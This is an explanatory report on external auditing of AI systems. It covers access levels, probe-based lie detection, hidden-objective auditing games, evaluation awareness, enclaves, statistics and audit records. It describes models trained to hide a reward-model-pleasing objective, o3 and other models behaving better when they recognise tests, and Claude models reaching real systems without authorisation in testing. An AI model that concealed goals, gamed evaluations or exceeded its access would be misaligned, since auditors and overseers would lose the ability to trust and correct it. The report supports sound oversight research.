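Developers have a serious objection to deeper access, because a leak of the weights could deprive them of their main asset and give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it. Casper and colleagues answer that the weights can stay on the developer's servers. An auditor could work through a restricted interface or in a secure room, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. Alternatively, the auditor could design tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer could run them on the real one. Casper and colleagues also suggest that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since AI companies regularly hire one another's staff.

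These measures don't remove the risk. An auditor could reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of internal numbers, so someone would have to settle disputes over particular requests. In 2024 Casper and colleagues still described designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem. Black-box access also carries risks, since people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train imitations of a model (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

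Reading activations can take little computing time. Goyal and colleagues extracted them for about 20,800 short conversations, on four open models, in 2.4 hours of graphics-processor time. Staff time may cost more. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often spend weeks finding fine-tuning settings that work, and an auditor without the developer's code would have to repeat that work.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the audit's scope and intended level of assurance. Under this rule, a developer would not have to expose a model's internals to support a modest claim. Applying it requires knowing roughly how much assurance each degree of access adds.

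### Measuring what access adds

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an audit needs in a study published on 25 November 2026. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit task in place of human auditors. They varied three resources: the degree of access to the model, the number of queries or conversations available, and the auditor's computing capacity, represented by the size of the probe. They scored the probes at every combination. Where probes score equally well at two combinations, an auditor could in principle trade some of one resource for more of another.

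**Estimating a fairness gap.** In this task, the probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups, like the difference between men's and women's selection rates in the hiring example. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes, used 1,155 of them to train the probes, and kept 253 for the final test. The probes used between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. The researchers tested access to the yes-or-no decision, the raw score, and each of three inner layers.

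More access to the model reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points for all but the smallest probes. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, though some of the smallest probes had so little capacity that their layers shrank to one or two units when they had to handle 50 or 100 queries. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's decisions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

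The auditor's main difficulty is having too few cases, and access to the model's activations does little to solve it. If a tool selects about half of each group and the auditor tests 50 people from each, the measured gap in selection rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 5,000 people from each group, the standard error falls to 1 point.

**Detecting substituted answers.** Suppose an auditor asks how the hiring tool scores a certain woman's application, and the firm returns the score of a similar applicant whom the tool treated better. To simulate this, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and replaced half of the responses with the response to a similar input that the model had classified the other way with about the same confidence. The probe had to classify each response as genuine or substituted.

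The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With only the yes-or-no decision, the probes scored about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or how much computing capacity they had. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer then added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which scored close to chance. Larger probes rarely helped, while more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe could see more than the decision.

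The result also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In an easier version of the task, the imaginary company swapped in the nearest input that had received the opposite decision. These inputs were borderline cases, and the auditor could detect the swap almost every time from their unusually weak raw scores alone. In both versions, the company handed over real activations from the wrong input. If it also forged activations to match the right input, the auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many more samples.

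For the last task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used four existing language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection that labels each reply as honest or a lie. A typical question was whether Bishkek is a city, and some conversations included a separate instruction to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not that instruction.

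The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the probe could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Summary of output probabilities | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| Activations from one layer near the output | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Activations from five more layers | 0.941 | 0.993 |

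Most of the benefit of access to activations came from a single layer. On average, 100 conversations with that layer's activations scored slightly higher than 3,000 without them, so extra data did not fully replace access. But the results differed across the four models. On Qwen, the smaller set with activations scored 0.983 and the larger set without them scored 0.884. On Gemma, the two were almost equal, at 0.930 and 0.932. On Mistral, the larger set without activations did better, by 0.883 to 0.849. An access rule based on tests of Qwen would therefore require more access than an auditor of Mistral needed to reach the same score.

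The probe's computing capacity mattered little. A probe 25 times larger improved the average by at most 0.035, and a simple statistical method with no hidden layers did about as well as the best probes.

The probes were much less reliable on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probe for Qwen still scored 0.870 in a new setting where the user announced a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question. In another, where the model deliberately gave the wrong letter in a multiple-choice test, the probe for Llama scored 0.492, slightly worse than guessing. It had scored 0.570 without access to activations. Extra training conversations lowered the score in seven of the eleven combinations of model and new lie type. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly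 have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would not help with a lie that arises in another way.

This study gives better evidence about the order of importance of the three resources than about how much of each a real audit needs. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had fewer than 1,000 weights, whereas a commercial hiring tool may have to interpret whole CVs. The researchers knew the right answer for every training example, which an auditor usually does not. The queries were fixed in advance, but a human auditor can choose each question based on the last answer. Another method might score higher with the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what is possible. No probe had access to the weights or could fine-tune the model, so the study does not test the strongest parts of the argument by Casper and colleagues.

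### A search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested human auditors on a problem closer to those that worry frontier developers. The researchers, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, gave a language model a secret objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that attributed 52 odd preferences to reward models, including one for recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these preferences. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers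 also trained it to hide this aim when questioned.

The teams knew nothing about the objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and one could only query the model. The organisers asked Team 3 not to use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable concepts.

| Team | Access | Total hours of work | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
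| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Queries only | More than 70 | No |

This result supports white-box access less strongly than it first appears to, because Team 3 had the weights and never used them. Its members wrote the opening words of the model's replies, for example that it "should remember not to mention" something, and let the model continue. In hundreds of these replies, they noticed repeated references to reward models and to an Oxford study. Searching the training data for these terms would have led them to the invented documents, though they found the documents slightly earlier through a coincidence of names. Team 3 therefore succeeded with black-box access to the model and access to surrounding records, while Team 4, which lacked those records, failed.

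The training data was unusually helpful in this case. Only one document in 10,000 was about reward models, but those documents described the preferences outright. A real model might acquire an unwanted objective from many weak influences that no search would find. Marks and colleagues believe that Team 4 could have succeeded in principle, because the model listed all 52 preferences when asked directly about the Oxford study.

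The comparison between teams is also rough because the teams differed in size and experience, and Team 4's researchers came from outside Anthropic. One member of a larger team found the answer in 1.5 hours, before most of the others were awake, and the organisers then separated that person from the rest as Team 1. Team 1's time is therefore not typical for an auditor with the same access.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a public copy of the experiment so that others could test auditing methods on it. In a larger follow-up, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3. They made 56 models by combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent audited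 the models with 13 different sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied openings and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. One tool, which altered the model's activations to try to make it more honest, lowered overall success to 22.3%.

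Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditing agent sometimes neglected a useful tool, failed to separate relevant evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same activations. Even the successful black-box tools helped little on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. Neither kind of access reliably revealed behaviour that a developer had deliberately taught the model to hide.

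### Models that recognise tests

Black-box auditors assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. Cen and Alur list this similarity to ordinary use among the method's advantages. In May 2026, Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* that the assumption no longer holds for the most capable models. These models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result, which Apollo calls "evaluation awareness".

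The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. Like other reasoning models, o3 writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. The researchers edited these steps and measured how often o3 then took covert actions. When they removed passages about whether it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who relied on the unedited test would have underestimated how often o3 acts covertly, and one with ordinary black-box access couldn't have edited the chain of thought.

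Reading the chain of thought may not be enough, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its own Mythos Preview model, which found written signs that the model recognised a test at a rate of 0.8%, and unwritten signs, detected from activations, at 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

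Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume the effect is always present in black-box tests. This goes further than its figures support, since they come from a few models and test settings, and Apollo would benefit from wider access because it evaluates models for their developers. Activations are an imperfect remedy. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did far worse on unfamiliar lies, and a detector of test awareness could fail in the same way. Still, the o3 experiment is a good reason not to accept a claim such as "our model does not deceive users" based on black-box tests alone. The problem hardly arises for a simple hiring classifier, which has no comparable ability to reason about its situation.

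Apollo Research wants outside evaluators of frontier models to have at least the unedited chain of thought, the relevant tools, activations, the right to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also proposes a parity rule, under which outsiders would get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used in their safety tests, unless the developer can show that this access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. An auditor could then repeat an activation experiment cited in the developer's safety report. The proposed minimum would matter most where a developer's staff run only black-box tests, because parity alone would entitle outsiders to nothing more.

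## Limits on time, scope and place

Two auditors with the same access to a model can reach conclusions of very different strength if they work under different terms. The company and the auditor usually agree in advance how long the audit will last and which dates, questions and systems it will cover. They may also agree how many queries the auditor can run, where the work will take place, who can be interviewed and what the company can remove from the report. Each of these terms rules out some conclusions, even if the company is honest.

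### What each restriction rules out

An auditor with only a few days of access has no time to follow up on what they find. Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool has two weeks, and notices on the ninth day that 40 applications in the employers' files are missing from the tool's logs. If the firm needs a week to explain the gap, the auditor must finish without knowing whether it was a harmless fault or a deletion. Extra days can change the findings. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two planned days at OpenAI became six, and the later visits led METR to revise its report significantly.

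Brundage and colleagues estimate what auditors of frontier developers could detect in engagements of different lengths. In a few weeks, with query access and some internal documents, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but would probably miss gaps between written policy and what staff do, and abilities that take skill to draw out. Over several months, with wider access, an auditor can also detect negligence and cherry-picked test results, though a company could still hide a long-running problem. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect most concealment only in engagements that last several years and cover the whole company.

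An audit is also limited by the dates it covers. An auditor who examines records from January to June can't tell when a fault began if it was already there on 1 January, or whether it came back in July. Rare events are easy to miss, and if a developer had no serious incident in those six months, the auditor can report that it has an incident procedure but not that staff follow it under pressure. A company that chooses the period can choose a quiet one, so the report should state who set the dates and why.

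An auditor who works from a fixed list of questions can't conclude that nothing else was wrong. If the only question is whether staff ran a bias test before each release, the auditor can answer "yes" even if the test was worthless. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and to adjust the scope as problems emerge. Companies can fairly object that they can't predict the cost of an open-ended audit. One compromise is to give the auditor a fixed list and the right to report any serious problem found while working through it.

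An auditor who examines only one system can't draw a conclusion about the whole company. A developer might protect its public chatbot well while its own staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). An auditor limited to public products would have had no basis for conclusions about those models.

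If an auditor must work on the company's premises, use its computers and take nothing away, a colleague can't recheck the analysis later. The company may also be able to watch the tests and prepare for them next time. An auditor who works only remotely avoids some of these problems but sees less of how staff behave.

Restrictions on interviews make it hard to compare policy with practice. If the firm that hired the auditor offers only its head of compliance for interview, the auditor can describe the release policy but has little basis for concluding that engineers follow it. An engineer is also unlikely to admit to skipping a test if the manager who set the deadline is in the room. The auditor should therefore choose at least some of the interviewees and speak to them alone.

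The audited company's right to redact limits the reader more than the auditor. The conclusion may keep its meaning if the company removes the technical details of a weapons test, but readers will trust it too much if the company removes a sentence explaining that half the logs were missing. Readers can't tell from a black bar which kind of information was removed. The auditor can help by stating whether the redactions removed anything important, as METR did in its report on OpenAI.

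If a company refuses access altogether without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the material was unfavourable. This goes further than accountants do when they lack evidence, since they only qualify their conclusion or decline to give one. An adverse inference would discourage needless secrecy, but it will sometimes be wrong because some companies refuse for fear of leaks. Brundage and colleagues would let the two sides take such disputes to arbitration.

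### How many tests are enough

The effect of a limit on queries is easier to calculate. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and the auditor tests *n* uses chosen at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an auditor runs *n* tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which all *n* tests would pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). With a few dozen tests or more, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the "rule of three".

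| Tests run, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 95,000 |
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 299 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

The auditor can use the same formula to decide how many tests to request. If the tool fails 1% of the time, the auditor needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For a fault that occurs 0.1% of the time, the auditor needs 2,995. To allow for one failure and still conclude that the rate is below 1%, the auditor must plan 473 tests instead of 299.

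If a company allows only 300 queries, the auditor cannot rule out faults much rarer than 1 in 100. An auditor who finds no failures should also report the upper bound on the failure rate. Running thousands of tests may be practical for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but not for an AI agent that works on each task for hours.

These figures hold only if the tests are a random sample of real use. If the hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of applicants who have taken a career break, and they make up 5% of real applicants, the fault affects 1% of all applicants. An auditor who tests a random sample of 299 would probably find it. If the auditor invents applications and none includes a career break, no number of tests will reveal the fault. If one in 200 includes a career break, the fault affects 0.1% of the test applications, and the auditor needs 2,995 tests to have the same chance of finding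 it.

The tests must also be independent. An auditor might write 30 questions and reword each one ten times. If the model always passes or fails all ten versions of a question together, the 300 results contain no more information than 30, and the upper bound is about 10% rather than 1%. The calculation also fails if a model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, as some of the most capable models do.

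Random sampling is a poor way to test safeguards against deliberate misuse. Perhaps only one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard, but whoever finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. Skilled testers who search for weak points are more likely to find it. But if they find nothing, the auditor can't use the rule of three to calculate how safe the system is, because the testers didn't choose their prompts at random.

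### How a conclusion expires

Even a well-supported conclusion applies only to one version of a system, with particular settings and users. If the hiring firm replaces the model behind its tool, the auditor's earlier results may no longer describe how the tool behaves.

A change of settings can have the same effect. In the earlier example, the women's selection rate was 92% of the men's. If an employer raises the pass mark to get a shorter list, and the tool then selects 10% of men and 7% of women, the ratio falls to 70%, although nobody has changed the model. A chatbot's settings include its filters, its standing instructions and the tools it can use, such as web search.

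The result can also differ between employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 30% of experienced applicants and 10% of inexperienced ones, regardless of sex. At an employer where half the men and half the women who apply are experienced, it selects 20% of each group. At another employer, 75% of the men and 50% of the women are experienced, so the tool selects 25% of men and 20% of women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is then 80%. An audit based on the first employer's applicants would not have shown this difference.

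### Keeping a conclusion up to date

The easiest remedy is to state the conditions under which an audit's conclusion holds. Brundage and colleagues suggest naming the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model, along with the changes that would require a new assessment. An employer could then see that an audit of version 4 does not cover version 5. But outsiders often can't see a change of settings, so they depend on the company to report it. Auditors and developers also haven't agreed how large a change in a model's abilities must be before it matters.

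A second remedy is to review the system after a specified event, such as a new release or a serious incident. This works well for a hiring tool with two releases a year. A developer that makes small changes every week might never trigger a review, even if fifty small changes add up to a large one. A review after an incident comes too late to prevent that harm, though it may prevent a repeat.

Continuous monitoring can catch small changes sooner. The auditor's software might run the same tests every day and raise an alert when the results shift, so it could detect the effect of a new pass mark within a day. Monitoring can only measure what a computer can test, so it would miss a gradual loss of interest in safety among the staff. The company might also learn the daily tests and adjust the system to pass them.

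Brundage and colleagues recommend combining these methods according to how quickly each part of a company changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously. This seems a better use of an auditor's time than repeating the whole audit every year. However, continuous monitoring would require a permanent connection to the company's systems, which someone would have to secure.

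Evaluators could also work inside the company for months or years. They could attend release meetings, notice when staff skip a step and ask about it the same day. At the third of the four AI Assurance Levels, the lead auditor stays for several years and may examine anything of concern.

The main drawback is that evaluators may lose their independence. People who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share the staff's view of which problems matter. They may also hope for a job there, or fear that a harsh report will end their access. Short visits can create some of this pressure too. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected its judgement calls while editing the OpenAI report, but it stood by its conclusions.

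Rotating the evaluators regularly would help, as would a waiting period before they could work for the company. A separate team that never works on site could also review their conclusions. Strict rules are hard to apply because few people have the necessary skills and many of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

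### Showing secret material safely

Developers often restrict access because they fear leaks, and this fear has some basis. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a developer may need to keep its weights secret even from some of its own staff.

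The LLaMA case is one of the examples given by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after consulting 39 experts. Google supported the project. They identified seven security risks of giving evaluators access:

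- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- theft of an evaluator's login details;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. They judged permission to modify a model the most dangerous overall, and permission to query it or read test results among the least dangerous. They judged that every kind of access carries some risk, even sending queries. They describe their ratings, which are expert judgements, as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and several of the real examples did not involve evaluators.

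For each risk, the taskforce proposed technical, procedural and contractual controls. To prevent theft, for example, a developer could use a computing environment that doesn't allow files to leave, screen the evaluators and require them to destroy data afterwards. Login details that expire automatically would reduce the risk of evaluators keeping access for too long. The taskforce also recommended logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries. This could expose a thief, but it could also let the developer study the auditor's tests, which Brundage and colleagues want secure environments to prevent. To avoid this, a neutral party could hold the logs and open them only if someone suspects a breach.

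The simplest way to show secret documents is to let the auditor read them on site. This suits a small number of very sensitive papers, such as an analysis of how someone could use a model to build a biological weapon. The auditor may have to write the report from memory and a few permitted notes. If the company keeps a sealed copy of the papers, a second auditor can check the conclusion later.

An audit firm may be able to review more confidential material if two or three people pass background checks, read everything and tell their colleagues only what they need to know. Companies use similar "clean teams" when they share confidential information before a merger. In an audit, the lead auditor may have to sign a conclusion based on evidence that only the team has seen. Dividing the material among several teams limits the damage from a leak but makes it easier to overlook a contradiction between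 two documents.

In a data room, the auditor can search and analyse a large collection of files but not download them. This makes it practical to examine thousands of records. The company decides which files to include, however, so the auditor still has to find out what is missing.

The auditor can also write a program that the company runs on its private data, and receive only the result. The hiring firm could count selections by sex this way without revealing any applicant's name. Outside researchers have used related software to study private data from the video platform Dailymotion, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). A dishonest company could run the program on different data or invent the answer. To make this harder, the auditor can include some questions whose answers it already knows, for example from the employers' own files.

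### A trial of secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It is meant to protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's test questions, which the evaluator wants to keep out of the model's future training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

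The process has four main steps:

1. The enclave starts, and its chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, so outsiders can check that it came from a genuine one.
3. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use. If it matches, they upload the model and the questions.
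4. The enclave runs the test after both sides have approved the code, sends the result to whoever they chose, and shuts down.

Either side can hide parts of its own code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Google announced the trial in August 2026 in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of harmful content specific to Singapore. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*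 by OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software. OpenMined's earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used an open-source model instead of one of Anthropic's own.

The 2026 trial was an advance because both sides had something valuable to lose, but the protection was incomplete. Google judged it too difficult to rewrite all its private code using open components, so AVERI agreed to proceed even though nobody outside Google could inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the report containing the software's fingerprint. An enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against the user. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner in this trial, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing more than the design intends.

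Trask and colleagues report no scores for Gemini, so their paper is evidence that the method can work rather than about Gemini's safety. They put the extra computing an enclave needs at less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review were the greater burden. The largest models would need many connected machines, a setup the trial did not attempt. An auditor who uses an enclave must separately establish that the uploaded model is the one customers use.

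Enclaves can have serious flaws of their own. The security firm Trail of Bits examined a system that WhatsApp built to process private messages with AI inside enclaves, and reported 28 problems in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Eight were severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protections. Common standards might make such flaws less likely, and the US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on methods that could inform voluntary standards.

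### Auditors as a weak point

A developer that shares secrets with an auditor also depends on the auditor's security. On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier that year, which it called near-misses. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either.

In March, a METR researcher put an AI-written program on a personal cloud server. A fault in the program silently turned off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the AI agents running there for its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in free credits that the developer had given METR for use on public models. METR was slow to notice because its normal work involves heavy use and many odd error messages. The key also had no spending limit. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, which limited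 the damage.

The incident in May came closer to exposing a developer's secrets. Attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models were probing METR's systems while METR had accidentally left a database open to queries through its public website. A bug made unpublished test data reachable, and the database included some sensitive model data that should not have been there. METR took the service offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An outside security researcher eventually found and reported it. METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

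METR already had a SOC 2 Type 1 report, but that covers only a single date. The RUSI taskforce assigned every technical control on its list to developers, but both of these faults were in the evaluator's own systems. The taskforce's proposal to assess evaluators' security before giving them access is therefore important, and developers should probably repeat the assessment during long engagements.

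Evaluators can also put outsiders at risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The models had reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured.

These cases support keeping the most sensitive material on the developer's systems and giving evaluators only the access they need. They do not justify refusing access altogether, because METR's account contains no evidence that a developer lost any secrets. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and increased its monitoring. Smaller evaluators may struggle to pay for similar measures, so strict security requirements could reduce the number of auditors.

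## What an audit package should contain

An audit package is the set of statements, records and test results that a company hands to its auditor. If the company assembles it before the audit starts, the auditor can spend the available days testing claims instead of waiting for files. Many AI companies would find this hard. Verma and colleagues report that developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to see documenting their data as time-consuming and optional.

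Each item in the package should let the auditor test a particular claim. For example, the auditor needs dated test and release records to check whether the hiring firm's staff test every new version for bias before release. A 200-page description of the tool's design would not help. If the firm has no record that could prove a claim wrong, it should reword or withdraw the claim.

### Twelve items and the tests they permit

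The package should open with a statement of claims signed by a senior manager. For each claim, the statement should give the period, the systems covered and a testable criterion, such as a minimum ratio of selection rates. The auditor can use it to plan the work and to hold the company to its original wording if a test goes badly. Having to sign gives the manager a reason to check the claims first, but the signature is not evidence that they are true.

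The package should also identify exactly which system the claims describe, including the model version and anything else that affects the result, such as filters, standing instructions or a pass mark. The auditor can then check whether customers used the version that staff tested.

A description of the intended use and the people affected lets the auditor compare how the system was meant to be used with how it is used. If the hiring firm designed its tool for graduate jobs but the logs show that employers used it to choose lorry drivers, the firm's tests may not apply to many of the applicants. The auditor can also look for groups that the tests left out, such as applicants over 50.

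Data descriptions should cover where the training and test data came from, whom the data represents, how people labelled it and what staff removed. The auditor can use these descriptions to judge whether the test data resembles real applicants. The auditor may also find that staff tested the tool on examples from its training data, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

The package should include the evaluation code for the company's own tests and the raw results, meaning every input, output and score. With these, the auditor can recalculate the company's summary, repeat the tests and look for scoring errors. The results should cover every run, including failed and abandoned ones, so that the auditor can tell whether staff ran a test several times and reported only the best score.

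An audit package should contain every version of the company's policies, with the dates each was in force, so that the auditor can judge each decision against the wording that applied at the time. The versions can also show whether the company relaxed a rule shortly before or after breaking it.

Decision records and approvals help the auditor establish who made a choice, when, and what information they had. Brundage and colleagues include approval emails, request tickets and escalation threads among the records a company might provide. If a manager must review test results before each release, the auditor can compare when the results arrived with when the manager approved the release. Approval two minutes after a 90-page report arrived suggests that the manager didn't read the report.

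The change log should list every change to the model, its data and its settings. The auditor can pick changes from it and check whether each one went through the required tests and approvals. The log also helps the auditor decide which earlier test results still apply.

Records of incidents and complaints let the auditor test a claim such as "we had no serious incidents", and comparing the two sets of records is often useful. Suppose an employer complained that the tool rejected every applicant from one college, but the incident register has no matching entry. Staff may have investigated and found nothing wrong, or they may have ignored the complaint. The auditor can ask for the complaint file to find out.

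Access logs record who opened or changed the model, the data or the settings. If a frontier developer claims that only twelve engineers can copy the weights of its most capable model, the auditor can compare the accounts in the log with the list of those engineers and with the dates people left the company.

The package should include earlier auditors' findings, with evidence that the company fixed the problems. The auditor should repeat the test that originally revealed each problem, because a repair ticket can be closed without the problem being fixed.

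The last item is a list of what the company withheld and why. For each record, the list should name the person who decided to withhold it and the claims it affects. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell a withheld record from one that never existed. An auditor who knows a record was withheld can ask to read it on site, look for other evidence, or report that they could not test a claim.

### What existing lists leave out

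Three existing lists overlap with this package. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. *List of ISO 42001 mandatory documents*, from the consultancy Advisera, covers the records required by ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Appendix C of Brundage and colleagues' proposal lists the kinds of access a frontier developer could give.

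| Item | AI Act, Annex IV | ISO/IEC 42001 | Brundage and colleagues, Appendix C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement of claims | Declaration that the system meets the Act | Statement of which controls apply | Signed management statements |
| Exact version | Yes | Technical documentation in general | Deployed versions and model history |
| Intended use and people affected | Yes | Yes | General system documentation |
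| Data descriptions | Yes | Yes | Summaries of training data |
| Evaluation code and raw results | Test logs and signed reports | Testing measures and monitoring results | Test data, prompts, scoring rules and outputs |
| Policy in force on each date | No | Policies and their review | Process documents |
| Decisions and approvals | Design choices | Management reviews | Yes |
| Change log | Relevant changes | Not listed | Model history and system logs |
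| Incidents and complaints | Monitoring plan | Reporting processes and corrective action | Yes |
| Access logs | No | Not listed | Access controls on computing |
| Earlier findings and repairs | No | Yes | Earlier reviews |
| List of withheld records | No | No | No |

Annex IV requires the most detail about how a system works. The provider must explain its main design choices and trade-offs, state how accurate the system is for specific groups, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An auditor could use those dates to check whether testing came before release. Annex IV requires much less about what happens once the system is on sale. For example, the provider must describe its plan for monitoring the system, but doesn't have to include a record of the complaints or incidents that the monitoring reveals.

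An auditor may also receive less detail from a smaller company. The European Commission's *Article 11*, as amended in 2026, allows start-ups, other small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps" to provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

The AI Act has separate rules on logs, the records a system makes automatically as it runs. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a fixed minimum: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Hiring tools have no such minimum, so a vendor might log each score but not the pass mark. An auditor would then struggle to explain why an applicant with 71 points failed in May when another with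 71 passed in June. aai-institute's *Record Keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, times and any user changes.

Even a complete log of the system's own events can miss the human part of a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs don't capture. A hiring log might record that a recruiter confirmed a rejection, but not whether the recruiter had opened the application.

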